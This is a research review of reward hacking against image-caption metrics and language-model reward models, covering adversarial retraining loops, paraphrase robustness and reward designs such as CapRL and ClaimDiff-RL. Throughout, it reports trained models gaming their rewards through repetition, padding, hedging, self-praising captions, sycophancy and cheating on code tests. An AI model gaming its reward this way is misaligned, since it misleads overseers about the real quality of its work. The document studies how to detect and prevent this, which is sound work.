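A developer who ran only the smaller search would conclude that the training had prevented 87% of the failures, but in the larger search it prevented 22%. The training made the retriever harder to fool, though much of the apparent safety came from stopping the search early.

The same could happen with a caption metric. If a developer picks the best of ten captions, or trains a captioning model for only a few rounds, the metric may look sound because the captions were only lightly optimized to score well on it. It helps to report how much optimization was used in the test along with whether the metric failed.

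### Using the retrained reward models in training

Tamber and colleagues also trained language models using scores from the original and retrained reward models. They tried two strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared the models' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the medium-strength combined reward won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% with the weaker penalty, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with the stronger one. These differences are statistically significant but small. The models trained on the retrained rewards also tended to stay closer to their starting point.

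The researchers interpret the results as reduced reward hacking. That is plausible, but they don't count exploits in the answers, and part of the gain could come from better ordinary accuracy, which rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. The more strongly retrained version is better evidence for their interpretation, because its accuracy was only 67.1% but training with it led to about the same improvement.

### When a correct rewording loses its score

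Training on near-miss negatives can also make a metric reject correct captions. A metric trained on many captions with one word changed, all labeled wrong, may start to reject any caption with a word changed. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* using *hard positives*, small rewordings that leave a caption correct.

Each image in the test has an original caption, a reworded one that is still true, and a false one. In 27,443 cases, a word or phrase was replaced. For example, "white horse in field" was reworded as "white horse within field", and the false caption was "white horse out of field". In another 28,748 cases, two phrases were swapped. "The crouched cat and the open door" was reworded as "the open door and the crouched cat", while the false caption described an open cat and a crouched door. The replacements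 came from a hand-written list covering 14 relations and 24 attributes.

A model passes the usual test if it scores the original caption above the false one. To pass the stricter test, it must score both correct captions above the false one. The researchers also measured oversensitivity by counting the cases in which only one correct caption outscored the false one. All the models in the table except the first are versions of CLIP retrained on hard negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP on captions with reordered words, while SVLC and DAC-LLM were trained on captions with single phrases replaced. Figures are percentages.

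| Model | Replaced: original wins | Replaced: both win | Replaced: only one wins | Swapped: original wins | Swapped: both win | Swapped: only one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Chance | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
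| People | 97 | 97 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When the errors are replaced words, DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP on the usual test, but only 2 points higher when a rewording of the correct caption must also outscore the flawed one. SVLC scores lower than CLIP on this stricter test. When the errors are swapped phrases, the retrained models keep most of their lead over CLIP on the stricter test.

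Average scores show the same problem. On replaced words, DAC-LLM gave the original captions an average cosine similarity of 0.160, the false ones 0.134 and the correct rewordings 0.131, so the correct rewordings scored slightly lower than the false captions. The original captions' average also fell from 0.234 under CLIP to 0.160 under DAC-LLM, so a cut-off chosen for CLIP would discard many good captions if used with DAC-LLM.

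Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If every edited caption is wrong, a model can lower its loss by detecting edits, without learning which edits change the meaning. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) found that synonyms and paraphrases also greatly changed the search results of CLIP models that had no such training. The paraphrase check therefore needs a measurement from before retraining, to show how much of the error retraining added.

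### Training on correct rewordings

The obvious remedy is to include correct rewordings in the training data. Kamath and colleagues had Llama 2, an open language model, reword 591,753 COCO captions without changing their meaning. They retrained CLIP on the original captions, each with one rewording and one hard negative, and compared it with a version trained without the rewordings.

| Training | Replaced: original wins | Replaced: both win | Replaced: only one wins | Swapped: original wins | Swapped: both win | Swapped: only one wins |
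|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and rewordings | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

The rewordings raised accuracy on the stricter test by only 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 for swapped phrases, and lowered it somewhat on the usual test. People still score about 40 points higher. The average scores are more encouraging than the accuracy. The false captions scored 0.012 below the originals and the correct rewordings only 0.001 below, compared with 0.008 and 0.005 for CLIP.

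Both kinds of example are necessary. A version trained on rewordings without hard negatives was the least oversensitive on replaced words, at 15.8%, but both correct captions won in only 49.8% of cases. It had learned that edits never matter. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a way to catch this, by reporting two numbers side by side:

- invariance error = average of |S(image, original) − S(image, paraphrase)|
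- positive rate = share of false captions that score below the original.

A metric that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of 0, but its positive rate would also be 0.

The type of rewording seems to matter too. When Kamath and colleagues trained only on swaps, accuracy on the stricter test for replaced words was 51.6%, compared with 58.0% when they trained on both types. They conclude that tolerance of one type of rewording doesn't carry over to the other. But the swap-only training also lacked negatives with replaced words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewordings.

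They also report that looser paraphrases, which change much more of the caption, made models more oversensitive, but their figures are mixed. Adding such paraphrases to SVLC lowered oversensitivity on replaced words from 39.9% to 29.8% but raised it on swapped phrases from 20.8% to 22.8%. The clearer harm was to accuracy on the stricter test for swapped phrases, which fell from 61.6% to 45.4%.

### Paraphrase training for reward models

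Reward models have the same weakness. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of better and worse answers from the RewardBench benchmark and applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better. These included paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, usually applied to both answers. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

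In one benchmark's mathematics problems, the better solution always put the final result in a box and the worse one always put it under a heading, so a model could identify the better solution by its format alone. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%.

To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training answer y for a prompt x as y′ and used the loss

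(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²,

where R is the model's score, s is the human rating and α = 10. If an answer has a rating of 3 and the model gives it 3.0 but gives its paraphrase 2.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Training therefore pushes the two scores together even when the original score is right. The table shows ranking accuracy in percent.

| Type of prompt | Standard training: original | Standard training: changed | Paraphrase training: original | Paraphrase training: changed |
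|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Accuracy on the changed answers rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 in safety, which the training data did not cover. The researchers emphasize that the drop in accuracy from original to changed answers shrank, by about half for harder chat. But more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original answers, and a smaller drop is an improvement only if accuracy on the changed answers is higher.

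Paraphrase training also helped against other kinds of change, which seems to conflict with the weak results that Tamber and colleagues report for it. But reWordBench uses changes chosen in advance, while Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that would fool each model. Paraphrase training may make scores steadier under ordinary changes of wording without removing the weaknesses that a search can find. Training a captioning model with reinforcement learning is closer to such a search than to a fixed set of changes.

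Wu and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and to train a language model on answers picked this way. The resulting answers won up to 59% of comparisons with answers produced using the standard reward model. Llama 3 judged the comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so its bias toward certain wording may have influenced both.

### What agreement with raters can and cannot catch

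Agreement with raters is the easiest check to pass. Retraining COMET on wrong numbers left its agreement with raters almost unchanged, although the metric remained rather insensitive to a changed digit. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers built systems that exploited four grammar correction metrics and outscored the best genuine systems. A simple combination of metrics ranked those systems lower, and the paper recommends testing resistance to such exploits as well as correlation with raters.

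The ratings for the 1,000 machine-written captions that Lee and colleagues collected suit this check better than those for Flickr8k, because raters were told to consider fluency as well as relevance and descriptiveness.

Small differences in agreement, such as the 1.1 points of tau between the two retrained versions of CLIPScore that Ma and colleagues compared, need a margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend paired comparisons with confidence intervals for caption metrics. Here, that would mean resampling the images many times and computing the difference in tau for each sample, to see whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

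## Repeating the cycle of exploitation and retraining

Retraining a metric on captions that exploited it changes which captions score highest. A captioning model trained on the new scores may produce flaws that the previous model didn't and that are therefore missing from the existing negatives. The most direct way to find these flaws is to train a captioning model on the retrained metric and read its captions.

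Ma and colleagues and the Self-Cap team both trained such a model but used its captions only to evaluate their method. Neither added the remaining errors to the negatives and retrained the metric again. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* reports one such error in Self-Cap's captions, which still repeated four-word sequences far more often than captions from the same model trained on CIDEr.

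### The loop, step by step

1. Train a captioning model to raise the current metric's score. Start from the model that has only imitated human captions, because a model that already pads its captions would mix old flaws with new ones. Keep the length of training and the penalty for drifting the same in every round, or a later metric may look better only because the search was weaker.
2. Read a sample of the highest-scoring captions next to their pictures, sort the flaws by kind and label the captions. Calling every caption bad does little harm in the first round, when nearly all of them are broken. It becomes riskier as the metric improves, because more of the captions will be good.
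3. Add the bad captions to the negatives from all earlier rounds. If they replaced the old ones, nothing in training would keep the score of "a horse in the horse area" low, and the next captioning model could return to it.
4. Retrain the metric from its original weights on the full set. Continuing from the last round's weights is cheaper, but a bias from one round, such as a penalty on long captions, could carry over into the next.
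5. Test the metric on held-out bad captions from every earlier round, and repeat the checks on paraphrases and human ratings.
6. Return to step 1. Stop when a full training run no longer makes any kind of overrated caption common.

The last step needs a definition of "common". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies language models that judge answers to problems, has a definition that could be adapted. Every 10 training steps, the model being trained answers 100 test problems twice. For each kind of error, the researchers compute the share of the 200 answers that contain it, are wrong and still pass the judge. Exploitation counts as having started when this share is at least 0.05 (10 answers) above its level before training at two checks in a row. Measuring the rise excludes mistakes that the judge accepted from the start.

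For a caption metric, a flawed caption could "pass" if it scores above the average human caption. The cycle would then stop when no kind of flawed caption passes during a full run. Each run has to be long enough for exploitation to appear. When the researchers built a judge with a deliberate loophole, exploitation began only at step 150, so a run of 100 steps would have missed it. It is also sensible to limit the number of rounds, since the stopping condition may never be met.

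### A metric retrained for every captioning model

Cui and colleagues built part of this loop into their 2018 metric by training new classifiers to distinguish human from machine captions for each captioning model they evaluated. They split the model's captions into two halves, trained a classifier on each half together with human captions, and used it to score the other half. This exposed each classifier to patterns typical of the captioning model it was scoring.

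They tested this on 12 systems from a 2015 captioning competition, comparing each system's average score with the share of its captions that people had judged at least as good as a human caption. The Pearson correlation (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation) was 0.939 when the training negatives included deliberately damaged captions and 0.821 when they did not. SPICE reached 0.759 and CIDEr 0.438. Twelve systems are too few to measure the benefit of the damaged captions precisely, but those captions clearly did not hurt agreement with people. Because each system gets its own classifier, the scores are not strictly on one scale.

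None of the 12 systems had been trained to raise this metric's score, so the result doesn't show which weaknesses in the metric such training would exploit. Cui and colleagues named gaming as a concern and left it to future work.

### Deciding that an output is truly bad

Labeling is the hardest step to automate, because a high score can mean that an output is overrated or simply that it is good. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to tell the difference. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very low. With both scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the training reward is

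R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is 8, 10 or 12. This applies only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Any other answer gets a lower reward.

With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 1 on both gets −9. The large λ matters because two models may disagree only about how good a good answer is. When the researchers weighted the models equally, the success rate of the attack fell from 93% to 16%.

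A filter then keeps an answer only if R₁ is above the threshold and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. To check that this finds bad answers, the researchers used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Disagreement between the two smaller models barely correlated with the gold model's scores among ordinary answers (−0.05), but had a strong negative correlation with them among adversarial answers (−0.70). Mild disagreement between two metrics is therefore a poor reason to label a caption bad.

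For comparison, they trained a language model on the target's score alone for three times as long as was useful. Only 3% of its answers on the training prompts passed the strict test for a successful attack, which requires an above-average target score and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The rest were often good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Labeling all of the overtrained model's answers as bad would have produced mostly wrong labels, unlike with the small captioning models of Ma and colleagues, whose captions were almost all bad.

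The attack also worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed 79 to 100% of the sampled attacks. One reward model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated text without punctuation. A language model is less reliable than people at checking these attacks. For the reward model that overrated answers containing gibberish, annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

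Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data in each round. They paired each with an above-average ordinary answer, labeled as preferred, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Adding more made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

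The reward model may still have had gaps after the attack stopped working, because the method can't find answers that both reward models overrate. The same limit would apply to captions. CLIPScore and PAC-S would make a poor pair, since both rely on CLIP and probably share many errors. It would be better to pair CLIPScore with a joint encoder or a multimodal judge.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

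Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran the loop for longer and varied its design. In each of four rounds, the latest language model generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to pick the better answer in each pair. They trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, then trained a language model to score higher on it. They usually repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

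The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance.

All three ways of handling earlier data improved on the first round. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than training on a fixed-size sample from every round or on only the newest data. This supports keeping earlier negatives, although the training set then grows each round. The version trained on only the newest data had no more comparisons than the first round, so its improvement probably came from training on what the current language model writes.

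Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was the most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, the model failed to recover from exploitation in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

Gains became small after three rounds, and every design still showed some exploitation after four. Wolf and colleagues also explain why theory does not guarantee that the loop will settle. A known convergence result for repeated retraining requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can favor a very different answer.

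The gold model labels every pair, including the good answers, with perfect consistency. A person repairing a caption metric would have fewer and noisier labels, so the experiment is easier than the real task in this respect.

### Training a detector alongside the exploiting model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal representation of an answer to estimate the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. A language model called the Hacker trains at the same time, with a reward that rises with both the reward model's score and log A. The Hacker therefore has to find answers that score well and escape detection, and the Auditor trains on those answers.

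To choose negatives, the researchers compare the Hacker's answer with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt:

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is the cosine between two directions in the reward model's representation, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 3, G is 1. When C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and S is only 0.1. When C is 0.2, S is 0.8 and the answer looks like an exploit.

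A buffer keeps up to 1,000 old exploits that the Auditor still misses, so that it doesn't forget them. When the buffer was cut to 250, the rate of cheating on coding tasks after the final training rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. Doubling the buffer to 2,000 changed little.

In that final training, the reward is the original score multiplied by A² or A³, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, and squaring these averages gives factors of about 0.79 and 0.04. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

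| Reward | Sycophancy (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Original, multiplied by the Auditor's factor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers removed about three quarters of the added sycophancy but less than half of the added cheating. Beigi and colleagues conclude that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix that a language model can eventually get around, while the Auditor acts throughout training.

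That explanation is only partly convincing. The Auditor is frozen during the final training, and the comparison doesn't include a reward model that was attacked and retrained again. The Auditor's lead could come from its many updates against the Hacker, its access to the internal representation, or both. The lead also depends on the kind of exploit the Auditor was trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy lowered cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%.

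### Whether the gaps shrink or move

Results from Wolf and colleagues and from Bukharin and colleagues suggest that gaps shrink with each round. But the first study measured average quality and the second measured the success of one attack, so neither shows which kinds of exploit remained.

Other studies give less reason to expect the gaps to close. In an experiment by Baldo and colleagues, retraining a reward model on known exploits did not prevent reward hacking. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended a loop of exploiting and patching simulated regulations from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Later outputs often used the same trick in a form that complied with the wording of the patch. Many of the patches were written rules that did not change the underlying reward, so retraining a metric might work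 better.

An experiment with grading rubrics suggests that repairs can help even if every round brings a new exploit, provided each exploit gains less than the one before. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a useless answer that satisfied a rubric, then revised the rubric so that an honest answer would win. The researchers accepted a revision only if it reduced the useless answer's lead, and they stopped after two rounds whether or not the attack still worked. New attacks still succeeded against some of the revised rubrics, where an attack counted as successful unless the honest answer led by at least 0.20. Even so, adding the attacks and repairs to the system raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points.

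If new exploits keep appearing, developers can also respond during training instead of between rounds. In Baldo and colleagues' method, a language model reads 32 recent outputs every five steps and proposes at most one new penalty, which a judge then applies to later outputs. The method found 20 undesirable patterns in 200 steps of training on counseling replies. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The average benchmark score late in training was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The penalties still helped after the reward model had been retrained on the patterns they targeted.

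The most likely change from round to round is that flaws in captions become harder to see. The first round produces repetition, which a reader can spot without the image. Once the metric penalizes repetition, a captioning model can still raise its score by adding plausible but absent objects in grammatical sentences, and finding those errors requires checking each caption against its image. Later rounds would then need more labeling work per caption, while the share of bad captions falls.

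## Choosing a reward for a captioning model and watching for exploitation

Repeatedly repairing a metric takes a lot of labeling. A developer can also start with a reward that is harder to exploit, or limit how far training can change the captioning model. The choice of reward depends partly on caption length. Metrics built on CLIP can score single sentences, but CLIP's text encoder cuts off long descriptions, so researchers have used language models to build rewards for those.

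### PAC-S++ as a reward

Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, updated PAC-S to PAC-S++ and tested it as a reward. PAC-S++ keeps the older metric's formula and generated training pairs. The main change is the use of low-rank adaptation to adjust every layer of both encoders instead of only the last projections. This raised tau on Composite from 55.7 to 58.3 and on Flickr8k-Expert by less than a point.

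To test the reward, the researchers had a small captioning model write five captions for each COCO image. Training made a caption more probable if its reward was above the average of the five. With ViT-B/32 image features, the model scored a CIDEr of 36.3 and repeated 5.1 words per caption. The same model trained on CLIPScore instead scored a CIDEr of 1.1 and repeated 12.2 words per caption.

PAC-S++ is therefore a much safer reward than CLIPScore, but the captions still contain far more repetition than before reinforcement learning, when the model repeated 1.5 words and had a CIDEr of 112.4. PAC-S++ also does no better as a reward here than the older PAC-S, even though it agrees more closely with human raters. In the Self-Cap experiments, which started from a model with the same scores, PAC-S gave a CIDEr of 40.7 and 5.1 repeated words.

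Adding human references to the reward helped more. RefPAC-S++ is the harmonic mean of PAC-S++ and the caption's similarity to the closest reference, so a caption must do well on both to score highly. Training on it gave a CIDEr of 109.1 and 1.8 repeated words, but this requires human captions for every training image.

Sarto and colleagues also give examples of errors that remain in fluent captions. One caption places a plane "between" two buildings when it is flying behind them. Others miscount partly hidden objects or add plausible background details that are not in the image.

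### Limiting drift with Direct CLIP-based Optimization

Direct CLIP-based Optimization, the 2024 method of Moratelli and colleagues, uses PAC-S as the reward but changes how the captioning model learns from it. It builds on the formula for the best model under a drift penalty of strength β. Rearranged, that formula says

r(c) = β × log(new probability of c / old probability of c) + constant.

The constant is the same for all captions of an image, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The model writes several captions, and PAC-S picks a winner w. For each other caption l, training tries to increase

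β × [ log(new p(w) / old p(w)) − log(new p(l) / old p(l)) ].

This turns reinforcement learning into a classification problem, where the model has to distinguish the winning caption from the rest. Comparisons with a larger gap in PAC-S count more. The method uses each probability relative to its old value, which keeps the model near its starting point.

The resulting captions passed a grammar check much more often than those from self-critical training with PAC-S. Both methods used the same metric, so most of the improvement probably came from the training method.

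A drift penalty protects best against text that was initially very improbable. In the earlier example with β = 0.01, a broken caption stayed rare even though its relative probability rose 148-fold. But "A girl in a white coat feeds a yellow horse" might start only ten times less probable than the correct caption, and the same increase would make it about 15 times more probable than the correct one. The penalty does little against fluent errors that the metric overrates.

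### What happens when one judge gives one score

For long captions, the simplest reward is a score from a multimodal judge. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this with two judges. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to write captions. Their training method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several captions for an image and learns from how far each one scores above or below the group's average.

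The two judges had opposite length biases. UnifiedReward, a reward model, scored short captions higher, and the captions shrank during training until the captioning model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the short captions in UnifiedReward's training data. The other judge, an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored long captions higher, and the captioning model wrote long passages unrelated to the image and repeatedly described its caption as high-quality.

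In a test called Prism, a text-only model then answered benchmark questions about each image from the caption alone. It averaged 39.9% accuracy with captions from the original model, 38.4% after training with UnifiedReward and 42.5% after training with the other judge. The wordy captions were therefore somewhat more useful than the originals. Xing and colleagues call judge rewards "fundamentally unreliable", which is a strong conclusion to draw from two models of about 3 billion parameters.

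### CapRL rewards captions that answer questions

CapRL's own reward uses the same idea as Prism. A caption is good if a language model that cannot see the image can use it to answer questions about the image. Each training image has multiple-choice questions, and the reward is the share that the text-only model gets right:

reward = correct answers / questions asked.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions. The researchers kept only those that a smaller model usually answered correctly with the image and usually got wrong without it. A question that a model can guess without the image rewards good and bad captions alike, and training on the discarded questions gave results about 1 point worse. The researchers also shuffled the answer options each time, because the text-only model tends to pick certain positions in the list.

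With this reward, Prism accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching the 72-billion-parameter model. Prism is almost the same task as the reward, so a large gain is expected. A separate experiment provides better evidence. The researchers recaptioned the images in two existing datasets and trained the same vision-language model separately on the old and new captions. The new captions raised the model's average over 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other.

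The reward doesn't penalize invented details that no question covers. If the questions for the picture of the girl and the horse are about the coat and the animal, a caption that gets both right but invents a red tractor still receives full marks. The reward also favors longer captions, because they cover more possible questions.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a later version that also covers video, addresses the length problem with a second reward. This reward equals 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Without it, over 30% of captions grew so long that the program cut them off. The reward stops captions from growing that long, but they can still contain a lot of padding without being penalized.

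The length reward does not check whether the added details are true. The table shows the effect of CapRL++ on video captions. Recall is the percentage of reference details that the caption covers, and precision is the percentage of the caption's details that the evaluation accepts.

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
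| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues point out that some of the rejected details may be true but missing from the references. This explanation is weaker for Dream-1K, where they used denser references and accepted plausible extra details. On images, accuracy fell less or not at all. On one benchmark, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5.

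### CCCaption adds a reward for being correct

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, found a less favorable result for CapRL on images. CapRL's model scored 66.91 on their correctness test, slightly below the 67.77 of the model it started from. They also plotted a training run in which correctness fell markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising.

Their remedy is to combine two rewards:

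reward = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness.

Completeness is again the share of questions that the caption answers, but several models write the questions so that they cover more of the image. For correctness, the program splits the caption into at most five short claims, and a multimodal judge scores each claim against the image. False claims are rare, so the correctness score varies little between captions. The researchers therefore set α to 0.05, which gives correctness 95% of the weight.

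The next table shows how versions trained with one or both rewards score on images of charts and on OCRBench, which tests how well models read text in images. "Answers" is the accuracy of a model answering questions from the caption, and "claims" is the correctness score.

| Reward | Charts: answers | Charts: claims | OCRBench: answers | OCRBench: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
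| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the OCRBench captions much less informative, and question accuracy fell by almost 10 points. A model can avoid false claims by making fewer risky claims. Combining the rewards avoided that loss and improved all four scores over the starting model.

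Correctness improved only slightly, though, from 70.19 to 70.57 across nine benchmarks, while question accuracy on a partly different set of nine rose from 50.05 to 52.80. One likely reason is that Qwen3-VL-2B was both the judge of correctness and the starting point for the captioning model, so the two probably misread images in similar ways. The judge also checked at most five claims per caption, so it may miss false details in long descriptions.

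### ClaimDiff-RL compares captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward that uses a reference caption written by Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a Google model. The same model acts as the judge and works in three steps:

1. It lists the visual differences between the new caption and the reference, such as the color of a coat or the number of chairs.
2. It checks each difference against the image. The new caption may be right, the reference may be right, or both may be right or wrong.
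3. It records the type and severity of each error on either side.

A formula then turns the errors into a reward. Let D be the number of differences, E_new and E_ref the severity-weighted errors in the two captions, and W the largest weight. The *relative* reward is

½ − ½ × (E_new − E_ref) / (W × D),

with the fraction limited to the range from −1 to 1. The *actor-only* reward ignores errors in the reference:

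1 − E_new / (W × D).

For example, with five differences and weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6, a new caption with one minor and one severe error has E_new = 2.6, and a reference with one minor error has E_ref = 1. The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/8 = 0.40, and the actor-only reward is 1 − 2.6/8 = 0.675.

The weights let a developer choose whether to reduce false claims or missing facts, but no setting had the fewest of both. With equal weights, captions trained on the relative reward averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts per image. With weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6, the averages were 1.60 and 0.76, and with weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 they were 1.32 and 0.92.

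*ClaimDiff-RL* describes several ways a captioning model can exploit such a reward. The model can hedge ("possibly a dog or a cat") or restate the same content, so the instructions tell the judge to count both as errors. A further penalty applies when a caption contains too many phrases such as "might be". If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would favor short, vague captions. The paper also acknowledges that the relative reward puts more pressure on the model to add specific claims, some of which may be false. These safeguards cover only the exploits the researchers anticipated, and a captioning model may find others.

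### VCap lets the reference propose facts and the image decide

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly, using the reference caption to suggest which facts to check and the image to settle any disagreement. A judge then gives the caption separate scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The text quality score penalizes statements such as "all elements have been described", which a model could use to praise its own caption.

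The researchers analyze the reward with a simplified model. Suppose an image contains N facts and the reference mentions m of them at random. A caption with c correct facts covers everything in the reference with probability

[c/N] × [(c − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)].

A false claim counts as detected only if it concerns one of the m facts in the reference. With e false claims, the chance that all of them escape is

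[(N − m)/N] × [(N − m − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − m − e + 1)/(N − e + 1)].

Both probabilities favor adding correct facts and removing false ones, however long the reference is, so Lu and colleagues expect that a model can surpass the captions it learns from. A longer reference makes false claims more likely to be detected. With 20 facts and two false claims, both claims go undetected 55% of the time if the reference mentions five facts and 24% of the time if it mentions ten.

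The calculation is weak because it assumes that errors fall at random. Training can push a captioning model to invent details in places that references rarely describe, such as the far background. The calculation would then underestimate how many errors go undetected.

Two rounds of training still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's factuality on the CapMAS benchmark from 76.25 to 86.42 and its coverage from 71.30 to 74.18. The second round used references from the model trained in the first. On one video benchmark, however, the rate of inconsistent answers rose from 11.77% to 13.67% as coverage rose from 71.73% to 83.57%, the same trade-off as in CapRL++. When people compared captions from different models, the VCap reward agreed with their preferences 61.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. That leaves a lot of room for a model to raise the reward without writing captions that people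 prefer.

### Stronger judges help but do not solve the problem

The judges that failed in the CapRL experiments were small. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested a far stronger one by asking Gemini-3-Pro-Preview for a single score from 0 to 10. The reward rose quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. When the judge had no reference caption, training lowered the model's average on a captioning benchmark from 69.5 to 65.8 and its score for counting objects from 44.1 to 31.1.

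With the same judge, images and starting model, the relative claim-by-claim reward raised the average to 71.5 and the counting score to 49.8. The developer's instructions to the judge can therefore matter as much as the judge's capability.

A further test suggests why the captions got shorter. Gemini checked the same captions for errors with and without a human reference. Without one, it found 36% fewer false claims and 45% fewer missing facts. People who reviewed about 300 of its labels in the main evaluation agreed with 87% of them, so most of the extra errors it found with a reference were probably real. If a judge often misses omissions, a captioning model can raise its score by leaving out anything it might get wrong.

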